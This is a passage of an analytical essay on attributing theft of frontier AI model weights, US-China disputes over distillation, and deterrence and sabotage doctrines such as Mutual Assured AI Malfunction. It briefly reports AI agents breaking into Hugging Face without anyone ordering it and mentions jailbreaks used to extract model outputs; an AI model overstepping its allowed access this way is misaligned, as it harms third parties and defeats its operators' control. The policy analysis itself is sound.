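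Artex is weak evidence by itself, because many people besides Chinese state hackers use it. The engineer had made the tool public and later withdrew it, but copies were still circulating, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* reported that the FBI had warned that the tool let even attackers with limited skills carry out sophisticated operations.

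On 4 December the Times reported that officials had become "more confident" that hackers linked to China were behind this breach and two others, at the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. According to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, American specialists based this on when the hackers were active and which networks they chose. The hours are some evidence, but people in Taiwan and Singapore keep the same office hours as people in Beijing, and anyone can work at night. The choice of targets is probably better evidence, since a criminal would have little use for a system that analyses public information for spies, although the FBI's database of criminal records would interest many more people.

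Microsoft had separately reported that Chinese groups used Artex against other organisations, but Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that this does not establish that the same groups attacked the American agencies. TechRadar wrote that the intruders stole data, but IBTimes UK's *CIA and US Spy Chiefs Hit by Data Breach* found that the original reports had not established whether anyone had viewed, copied or removed anything. People were therefore publicly naming a culprit before it had been publicly established whether a theft had occurred.

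By that evening, none of the affected agencies had publicly confirmed who was responsible, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool*. China's embassy denied the accusation. Similarly, in 2025, *Congressional Budget Office hacked, China suspected in breach* (Lyngaas, 2025) quoted an unnamed official who suspected Chinese state hackers, while the official email to congressional staff did not name a culprit. Anonymous accusations let officials warn the public without committing the government to a response, but they also make it impossible for outsiders to judge the evidence.

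Rid and Buchanan wrote that "attribution is what states make of it", and politics clearly influenced the reaction in this case. Shortly before a summit with President Xi in November, President Trump said, "We spy on China; they spy on us." A president who considers spying normal may see little reason to announce who took a model, however good the evidence.

### What a 75% probability would justify

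A moderately good clue can raise the probability that a certain state stole a model from 50% to 75%. Suppose investigators begin with even odds that the state did it, then find evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the state did it as if somebody else did. In 200 cases that begin with even odds, the state would be guilty in 100 and innocent in 100. If the evidence turned up in 60 of the guilty cases, it would turn up in 20 of the innocent ones. The state would therefore be guilty in 60 of the 80 cases with that evidence, or 75%.

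The table shows that the result depends heavily on the starting point. The last column gives the result if there is a second, equally good piece of evidence that is independent of the first.

| Probability before the evidence | After one piece of evidence | After two independent pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 69% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 80% | 92% | 97% |

Investigators who already suspect China can therefore become almost certain on evidence that would leave others doubtful. The last column is also easy to misuse, because clues are often related. Someone who wanted to frame China could use Artex during Beijing office hours, and an investigator who treated the tool and the hours as independent clues would overestimate the probability that China was responsible.

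American analysts would call a 75% chance that the state is guilty "likely". Whether that is enough to justify punishment depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If punishing an innocent state would do three times as much harm as punishing a guilty one would do good, 75% is the break-even point. If it would do nine times as much, the victim should wait until it is 90% sure.

Some responses are sensible even when confidence about who took the model is well below 75%. The company can change its credentials and search for other intruders, and the government can warn other laboratories, whoever the thief was. A confidential protest would also do little harm if mistaken. I would want more confidence before imposing public sanctions.

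They are public and hard to withdraw, and an innocent government would probably retaliate. A one-in-four chance of error is far too high for sabotage or military force.

A victim that waits for better evidence may also respond too late. A stolen model that the thief can't improve is useful for roughly as long as the lead it closed, or six to nine months on present estimates, so a year-long investigation would finish after most of the damage was done. Punishing the thief then could not restore the lead, though it might discourage the next theft.

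### When better evidence weakens deterrence

Deterrence is harder when the victim can't be sure whom to punish. In the Titan Rain attacks of the early 2000s, hackers took helicopter specifications and flight-planning software from US military networks. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, the US didn't retaliate because it wasn't sure who was responsible.

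*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Several potential attackers each decide whether to attack one defender. The defender receives an unreliable signal about whether an attack has happened and who did it. It wants to punish the guilty attacker and nobody else, so it retaliates only when it is sure enough. Each attacker weighs what it would gain against the added risk of punishment.

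In this model, one attacker's aggression encourages the others. Suppose two states steal equally often and leave similar traces. After an ambiguous theft, each is 50% likely to be guilty. If one triples its thefts, the chance that the other is guilty falls to 25%, so the other has less to fear and may steal more as well. *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, by Baliga and colleagues, warns that concentrating on China and Russia tempts other adversaries to be more aggressive. Because American weights are an obvious target for China, any other state or group that steals them can more easily avoid suspicion.

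Better detection and fewer false alarms usually help the defender. The defender is also better off missing a theft than identifying the wrong culprit, because a state that expects to be punished for others' thefts has less to lose by committing its own.

But some improvements can backfire. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is at least 70% sure who is responsible. It detects ten intrusions of a certain type each year, and a particular state is behind eight of them. The government is therefore 80% sure each time, and punishes that state. It then installs sensors that detect ten more intrusions of the same type, but the state is behind only four of these. If the government can't tell the two groups apart, it is now only 60% sure each time (12 cases out of 20), so it no longer retaliates for any of them.

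Seeking too much certainty can have a similar effect. Suppose that, instead of new sensors, the government gets a forensic test that sorts the original ten cases into two groups of five. The state is guilty of all five in one group and three in the other. The government used to punish the state in all ten cases, but now does so only in the five it is certain about. This avoids two mistaken punishments but leaves three intrusions unpunished, so the state has less reason to hold back. Avoiding the mistakes may be worth that loss of deterrence.

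Baliga and colleagues find that the defender does better if it can commit to a retaliation policy in advance, since it might otherwise hesitate after an attack. Punishing a state on very weak evidence gives it little reason to refrain from attacking, so the policy should not increase retaliation after every signal. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. Its example is a theft of fighter jet plans that seems to come from China, when others could easily have faked the signs.

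Detailed access logs and watermarks are more valuable to AI companies than an alarm that only reports suspicious traffic, because they could help identify a thief, while the alarm might add to the number of unsolved cases. The deterrence model also assumes that attackers choose to attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone deciding that they should, so there was no decision to deter. A threat against the company could only have given it a stronger reason to contain its agents beforehand.

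## How have Washington and Beijing handled charges of copying?

In 2026 the US government repeatedly accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and China rejected the charges. Over the same months, Presidents Trump and Xi met three times and agreed to hold regular talks on AI. The charges all concerned distillation, not stolen weights, but they are the best direct evidence of how the two governments behave when one believes the other's companies are taking its technology.

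### The April memo and the bill in Congress

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo saying that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models. According to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, he said the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, as well as jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. He accepted that distillation also has legitimate uses, and he didn't name any Chinese models.

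Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) described the culprits as "China-backed" and noted that the charge could complicate Trump's coming visit to Beijing. But Washington's sentence about foreign entities only places them in China, which left it room to ask Beijing to restrain its companies without accusing Beijing of ordering the copying.

In a memo, Kratsios promised to share intelligence with AI companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold the copiers accountable. The memo wasn't binding, and the administration announced no sanctions with it, according to The Next Web (2026). The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. China's embassy called the memo's charge "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

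Congress was considering penalties at the same time. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in the House on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) explains how it would work:

1. The executive branch would have 180 days to identify who had extracted American models' abilities and who had supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would also have to document any material help from foreign governments.
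2. It would publish a list of the attackers and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years.
3. Officials would vote on whether to put the attackers on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. American companies need a licence to sell advanced chips and other controlled technology to anyone on it.
4. The president could also freeze the attackers' property, but wouldn't have to.

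Just Security thinks the president's discretion under the bill is useful because he could offer not to act if the companies stopped copying. It would also let a president who wanted good relations with Beijing do nothing. When Just Security assessed the bill, it still had to pass the full House and the Senate, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill.

An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but in June the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The administration could have blacklisted the firms without a new law. Lack of evidence was probably not the obstacle, since a listing requires only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company threatens American security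 or foreign policy interests.

China could also retaliate. An earlier Just Security article pointed out that it can restrict exports of critical minerals, and that the United States has little capacity of its own to separate heavy rare earths. As part of a trade truce with China, Washington had already suspended a rule that extended the blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, trading away some of its leverage over Chinese technology companies.

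One measure from June did concern the theft of models themselves. In a presidential memorandum, Trump directed the defence secretary, the head of the NSA and other senior officials to work with companies to prevent advanced models from being "stolen, copied or compromised", in the words of Government Executive (2026). The measure was domestic and defensive, and imposed nothing on China.

### Moonshot and the threat of sanctions

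On 22 July the White House's Kratsios wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot had just unveiled K3 and said it could compete with the leading American models. According to AFP's *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, Kratsios also accused the company of building an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He said it had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used others in Thailand. He didn't say what would happen to the company.

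Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had been more threatening the day before, telling Fox Business that the United States could sanction foreign companies for this kind of theft. He said officials were finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones. A deliberate watermark could be good evidence of copying, but he didn't identify the models in the remarks AFP quoted. He also raised the possibility of additions to the Entity List, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026).

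Hamit reports that some industry experts doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because Fable was so new. The dates support their doubts, since the suspension in June would have left Moonshot with only about three weeks of access to Fable 5 in total before it unveiled K3. That is too short to build a frontier model around another model's answers, but Mistral's quick gains with Large 4 suggest that it might be long enough to improve a nearly finished one. Kratsios's claim that Moonshot used Fable may therefore be true even if Fable explains little of K3's performance.

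Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that month that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Bessent had said officials would look at the matter in the "coming days or weeks", but the US doesn't appear to have sanctioned Moonshot for distillation as of early December.

### The September advisory

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency, CISA, published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American frontier models since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). They also listed the American models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese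 AI firms*). Other governments and companies could check some of these details against their own records, which they could not do with the April memo.

The word "likely" leaves some doubt about whether Beijing knew about the copying, and saying that it knew is a much weaker charge than saying that it ordered the copying. Chinese officials could have learned of it from the American companies' public complaints alone.

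The agencies went further, writing that distillation formed "the core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The public evidence doesn't establish that. Just Security, which favours sanctions, had written that the public record didn't yet show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. The agencies may know more than they published.

Some support for their view came in November, when American companies' defences seemed to be working. Z.ai missed that month's planned release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to one unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay suggests that copying saves Z.ai time, but it doesn't show that copying is the core of its work. The company still released a smaller new model,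 GLM-5.4, on 23 November.

### The order against DeepSeek

On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security published an order telling federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The department justified the order on grounds other than copying. MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* lists them as DeepSeek's storage of users' data in China, security flaws in its products and the risk of inaccurate or biased answers.

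Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had signed the order on 24 July, according to MeriTalk and other accounts, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates his letter to 26 June. Even if the July date is right, the order had been in force for almost three months before it became public. Agencies had 60 days to ask for exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so that period had also ended by then. The delay may have been routine, but it kept the order out of the news until after Trump's September summit with Xi.

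The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's models. Contractors that find one in their work for civilian agencies must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The main argument for the order is weaker when an American company runs DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own servers, because it needn't send any data to China. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026).

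Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out. The company lost the federal civilian agencies as a customer, but they probably bought little from it.

### Which penalties took effect

The table separates the measures that took effect from those that officials or legislators only proposed.

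| Measure | Stated reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Distillation | Advanced by a House committee in April, but still needed votes in both chambers |
| Entity List entries for DeepSeek and over 100 other firms | National security | Approved by an official panel, then held back in June |
| Sanctions on companies that distil American models | Distillation | Threatened in July and apparently not imposed |
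| Removal of DeepSeek from civilian agencies | Data security | In force since July |
| Sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google | Stolen trade secrets | Imposed on 19 October |
| Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Access to advanced chips | In force since 19 November |
| Entity List entries for Megaspeed, an Alibaba unit and five others | Risk of chip smuggling | Announced on 23 November |

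The government had apparently not imposed any of its penalties with distillation as the stated reason. The closest case was Alibaba, which the September advisory had named and whose Singapore unit was on the November blacklist. But Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the Commerce Department cited the risk that the listed firms would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, and that Alibaba denied ever doing this.

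Blacklisting a developer would also have a limited effect. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise the Chinese armed forces, but Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The list restricts what American companies can sell to Z.ai, but it didn't stop Amazon's cloud service from offering GLM-5.3.

The chip rule will probably do more to slow Chinese developers than any penalty for distillation. It requires licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Operators already offering this service have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that defences against distillation would take effect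 sooner, because copied answers go into the later stages of training. Limits on remote computing would do more harm to the first and largest stage, on which new flagship models depend.

A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its computing power abroad. If each new model were still as close to the American frontier at release as before, yearly releases would put Moonshot about three months further behind on average, because its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That is a large change when the American lead is six to nine months. But Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, so it may avoid much of the delay.

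### How Beijing replied

Beijing says that distillation is common practice, that the American charges are groundless and that it would answer suppression of its companies with "resolute countermeasures". It attributes China's progress in AI to domestic research, investment and international cooperation. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) similarly describes the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls and a sign of American unease about Chinese open models.

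The point about common practice is correct, and Kratsios conceded much the same. Global Times cites a Bloomberg report that Meta used Alibaba's Qwen and other models to train one of its own. But Alibaba lets anyone download many of its Qwen models, whereas the American companies complain of fraudulent accounts and broken terms of service. Beijing's argument doesn't address that complaint, although its officials are right that outsiders have seen little of the underlying evidence.

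China has its own security complaints. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. He wrote that some countries could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, and that this seriously threatened China's critical infrastructure. But according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), he didn't claim that anyone had used either model against China. Chen's article appeared about a week after the American advisory, though it covered six broad AI risks and was not simply a reply.

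Chen called AI an "international public good" and criticised foreign export controls and closed models. Beijing may be less committed to openness than that suggests. In July it was reportedly consulting on export controls for Chinese model weights. If it adopted them, Chinese developers might have to stop giving away their best models, and both governments would be trying to keep weights from each other.

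China threatened retaliation more sharply over chips. After the Commerce Department announced the rule on overseas data centres on 16 November, China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

### The summits and the incident channel

The two presidents kept meeting throughout these disputes, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The first two meetings produced a framework for cutting tariffs, an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

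The AI agreement came in September, less than three weeks after the advisory. The White House announced a channel for communicating about serious incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred name for the technology. Bessent, who had threatened sanctions in July, had focused on creating the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

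China's commerce ministry has since said that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States. The officials responsible for AI were therefore also bargaining over tariffs and farm goods. That gave both sides a reason to keep talking when a dispute broke out, but also a reason to avoid accusations that might spoil a trade deal.

Bessent gave the fullest public account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control, and said they had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports no mention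 of distillation or stolen models among those purposes.

The channel therefore probably doesn't cover theft as such. "Serious incidents" could include an intrusion that AI agents carried out without anyone ordering it, like the one at Hugging Face in July. If something similar happened to a Chinese laboratory, Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident. But a thief has no reason to report a secret theft, and the victim may not want to reveal how it found out. Nothing in the public description would stop a victim from complaining through the channel or oblige the other side to answer.

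#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, the day the chip rule took effect. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

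BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. This needs better confirmation, because the Chinese accounts mention no such agreement and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. BigGo Finance also says the presidents discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, which is more plausible.

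China's official account left out the chip dispute. Xi said the two countries should constructively manage the differences they couldn't yet resolve and prevent escalation. Trump had also wanted to avoid a quarrel. When asked that week about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he said he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Four days after the meeting, his administration announced the blacklist that included Alibaba's unit.

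### Why the talks survived the accusations

The two governments kept cooperating while the accusations continued, partly because they had more at stake in trade than in distillation. Washington wanted farm sales and rare earths, and Beijing wanted lower tariffs and access to chips. The Americans also made most of their charges against companies. Even the September advisory, which implicated the Chinese government, said only that it probably knew about the copying. Xi could dismiss such charges without answering for an operation by his own intelligence services.

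The talks may have survived because the US government avoided the harsher penalties. It had the legal power to blacklist DeepSeek but didn't use it, so nobody knows whether Xi would still have received Trump warmly in Shenzhen if it had. The chip rule suggests that the relationship could withstand some economic harm, but China had only threatened countermeasures by then, and the rule's full effects were still months away.

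Stealing weights would be harder to treat as a commercial dispute than distillation. Distillation isn't clearly illegal, but breaking into a laboratory and copying its weights would be a crime. If the thief worked for Chinese intelligence, Washington would be accusing the Chinese government itself. Washington has already responded more severely to a theft of documents than to the copying of millions of answers. It imposed sanctions over the Ding case, in which a court had convicted a named person. After a secret intrusion, it would probably have a stronger complaint than it had against Moonshot, but less evidence it was willing to publish.

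## Could a theft lead to sabotage or military force?

The United States has usually responded to foreign spying with indictments, sanctions and expulsions of diplomats, and it would probably respond to the theft of a frontier model the same way at first. Leaders would turn to sabotage or military force only if they believed that the stolen model, or the next one, could give one country lasting power over the other. No current model appears able to do that, but some strategists expect governments to act as though a future one might.

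### How the United States answered earlier espionage

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking into Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other American companies to steal business secrets. These were the first such charges the United States had brought against another government's hackers. China denied the charges and suspended its participation in a joint US-China working group on cyber issues. None of the officers has appeared in an American court.

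The next year the Obama administration prepared sanctions on Chinese companies that had profited from hacking, but did not impose them. In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack trade secrets to help its own companies, or knowingly support such hacking. The agreement didn't cover ordinary spying. Hackers whom officials linked to China had recently taken records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," said James Clapper, the director of national intelligence.

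The agreement held for a few years at most. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported a steep fall in Chinese break-ins, but the decline began in mid-2014, so the indictments and a shake-up of the Chinese armed forces may explain part of it. In November 2018 a senior NSA official said publicly that China had broken the agreement. Lohn recalls more optimism in 2015 than there is today.

Whether the theft of a frontier model broke that agreement could depend on how China used the model, which Washington might not know. If a Chinese spy agency used it to find software flaws, Beijing could call this ordinary espionage, which both countries practise. But if the agency passed the weights to Alibaba, it would be doing what Xi had promised to prevent.

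The United States responded more harshly to Russia's SolarWinds operation. Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software and used it to get into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In April 2021, four months after the discovery, the Biden administration expelled ten diplomats, imposed sanctions on six Russian technology companies and restricted American banks' dealings in Russian government debt. The measures were also a response to Russian interference in the 2020 election. Russia expelled ten Americans in return. Biden said he could have gone further but chose not to.

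Washington did less about Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group behind the telecoms break-ins that came to light in 2024. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned one company in Sichuan. That December the Financial Times reported that the Trump administration had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign, to avoid upsetting the trade truce. Six months later, the administration made a similar choice about blacklisting DeepSeek.

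The Foreign Affairs article *America's Endangered AI* (2026) cites a catalogue of more than 300 severe cases of Chinese cyber-espionage and intellectual property theft between 1995 and 2024. The United States did not respond to any of them with military force. If each case had carried a 1% chance of a military response, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases would have been about 5%. The risk after a typical theft is therefore probably below 1%, though this assumes the cases are independent, and the theft of a leading American model would not be typical.

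The article argues that weak responses encourage further theft. It says Washington should declare large-scale theft of AI a strategic attack and respond with sanctions, export controls, prosecutions and, if necessary, disruption of the adversary's infrastructure. The general idea has support among specialists. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 people from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI first in importance.

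### What people do in experiments and war games

In 2019 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider published a survey experiment on how Americans would want to respond to an attack. They kept the damage the same and varied whether the attacker used hacking, conventional weapons or nuclear weapons. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a hacking attack, even when they thought it was as serious as the others.

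In a 2023 study, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin varied more details of the scenario, including how certain the government was about the attacker and how long it had taken to find out. Support for retaliation was lower when the culprit was uncertain or the accusation came late, and these two details affected support more than the attacker's methods or the scale of the damage did. If a model were stolen, the culprit would probably be uncertain and the accusation late.

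Officials and officers have also been cautious. Schneider reviewed six war games that the US Naval War College ran from 2011 to 2016 and found that in five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun. She and her colleagues later ran a game with 580 players. Some learned that hackers could exploit a weakness in their own country's nuclear command system, and some had a way to exploit the other side's. Fear of the weakness in their own system didn't push players into using nuclear weapons first. But among players with an exploit, overconfidence in it encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces.

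That last result is relevant if the stolen model is good at hacking. If the model found a flaw in an American military network, Chinese leaders might rely on that flaw too much in a crisis. The theft would then have made war more likely even without American retaliation.

These studies are reassuring about ordinary hacking, but respondents and players usually faced damage, such as to a power supply. A theft of weights damages nothing, so people should react more calmly to it. However, none of these participants had to decide how to respond to losing a technology they expected to determine the balance of power.

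Games about AI come closer to that decision. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies. The game's developers found that governments that saw themselves as falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". In Robot Insurgency, a 2025 RAND exercise, players acting as senior American officials had to respond to cyberattacks by AI agents without knowing who, if anyone, controlled the agents.

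Neither was built around a theft. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) describes a state stealing the weights of a very powerful model from an American developer, but only as a planning scenario for the federal government. Even a game about such a theft would be modest evidence, because the players know that nobody will die if they choose war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Schmidt and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, makes the best-known argument that AI will break the pattern of restraint. It argues that a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might develop weapons that nobody could resist, and that its rivals could not rely on its promises. The paper predicts that rivals would therefore sabotage any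 project that seemed close to succeeding, and that no government would dare to bid openly for dominance because all of them could foresee this.

Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In the Cold War, states threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to disable a rival's AI project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that this removes the need for attribution, because a government can slow down for fear of sabotage without knowing which rival would carry it out.

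The threats escalate in steps, so that a country can show its alarm without starting a war. Stealing weights is one of the covert measures near the bottom, along with degrading a rival's training runs. Open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres are higher up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also puts the destruction of chip supply chains at the extreme end.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, divides the prediction into three claims and gives his own probability for each:

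1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down to avoid a world war (60%).

The chance that all three hold is about 25%. The same estimates imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, which is the outcome closest to war. These are one researcher's guesses about a situation that may never arise, but they show that someone can consider MAIM both fairly plausible and very dangerous.

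#### What the critics say

Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he repeats an objection he and two colleagues made earlier, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment to attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small improvements, unevenly across fields, none of which would justify a war. If leaders adopted MAIM anyway, he argues, each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack because it misread the other.

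AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* discusses the same weakness. A government can't threaten a rival's project at the right time if it doesn't know how far along the project is. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. He and Delaney have questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart.

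Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country could pull far ahead once AI systems did all the research on their successors, and they propose making that point a red line. They add that a vague line can still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But everyone would notice a blackout, while a laboratory could hand the last of its research to AI without outsiders noticing. The red line would work only if rivals could inspect each other's laboratories or spy on them very well.

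They also argue that the dangers their critics describe would arise in any race to superintelligence. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives them some support. It treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would do best by cooperating but each has a reason to cheat whatever the other does. In the model, cooperation produces the fastest economic growth, yet the United States and China both choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of striking first makes the outcome more unstable. The model's results follow from the payoffs its author chose, so they don't show whether real governments see the race that way.

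Mazarr thinks that at present they don't. He believes American leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. He would rather have both governments promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and harden their societies in case the promise is broken. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack.

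### Whether a theft could calm the rival

Under MAIM, the country about to be left behind is the most frightened, but stealing the leader's model could make it less so. Delaney gives this as one reason China might never attack. If China can keep stealing weights even while AI is rapidly improving itself, the United States may never gain a large lead. If the prospect of theft halved his 60% estimate for the second claim, the chance of the dangerous outcome would fall from 17% to about 8%.

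Hendrycks and Khoja write that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of either disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

A theft also gives the rival information. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, Kreps sees danger in a long period of ambiguity before anyone reaches human-level AI. A government that can't see inside a foreign laboratory may plan for the worst and speed up its own work, which alarms the other side. If it had a copy of the model, it could run tests and would have to guess less. But the tests would show only what the laboratory had on the day of the theft, and the thief might become more afraid if the model proved better than expected.

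A third argument is that if the loser of a race can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less disastrous, so both sides have less reason to hurry. A short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, concludes that better protection of weights could make a race worse, though it calls this only a plausible effect.

A theft would probably make the victim more fearful. Suppose an American company has a model that can do most AI research, and needs another eight months to build a far more powerful one. China steals the model but has a fifth of the compute, so it would need about 40 months to do the same. That estimate could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, so cautious American officials would assume ten months. That would leave them only two months for safety testing or negotiation. If China had first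 needed 18 months to build an equal model, they would have had 20.

The calming effect also depends on the thief having enough chips to compete. Delaney notes that China's shortage of compute might leave it behind even with the same models. In that case Chinese leaders would know exactly what the Americans had and still expect to lose, which could be worse for peace than not knowing.

The aftermath of a discovered theft may be more dangerous than the theft. The American laboratory would tighten its security, and the rival could no longer monitor its work, just after learning how good its models were. Hendrycks and colleagues think that security able to withstand a superpower is implausible, and that attempting it could escalate tensions. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not pursue RAND's highest security level. This is a poor reason to leave a laboratory vulnerable,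 since criminals and smaller states could exploit the same weaknesses. Agreed inspections could give a rival much of the same reassurance without giving it the weights, but the two governments would first have to develop the methods, and each would need to be sure it was seeing the other's best model.

### From a theft to a crisis

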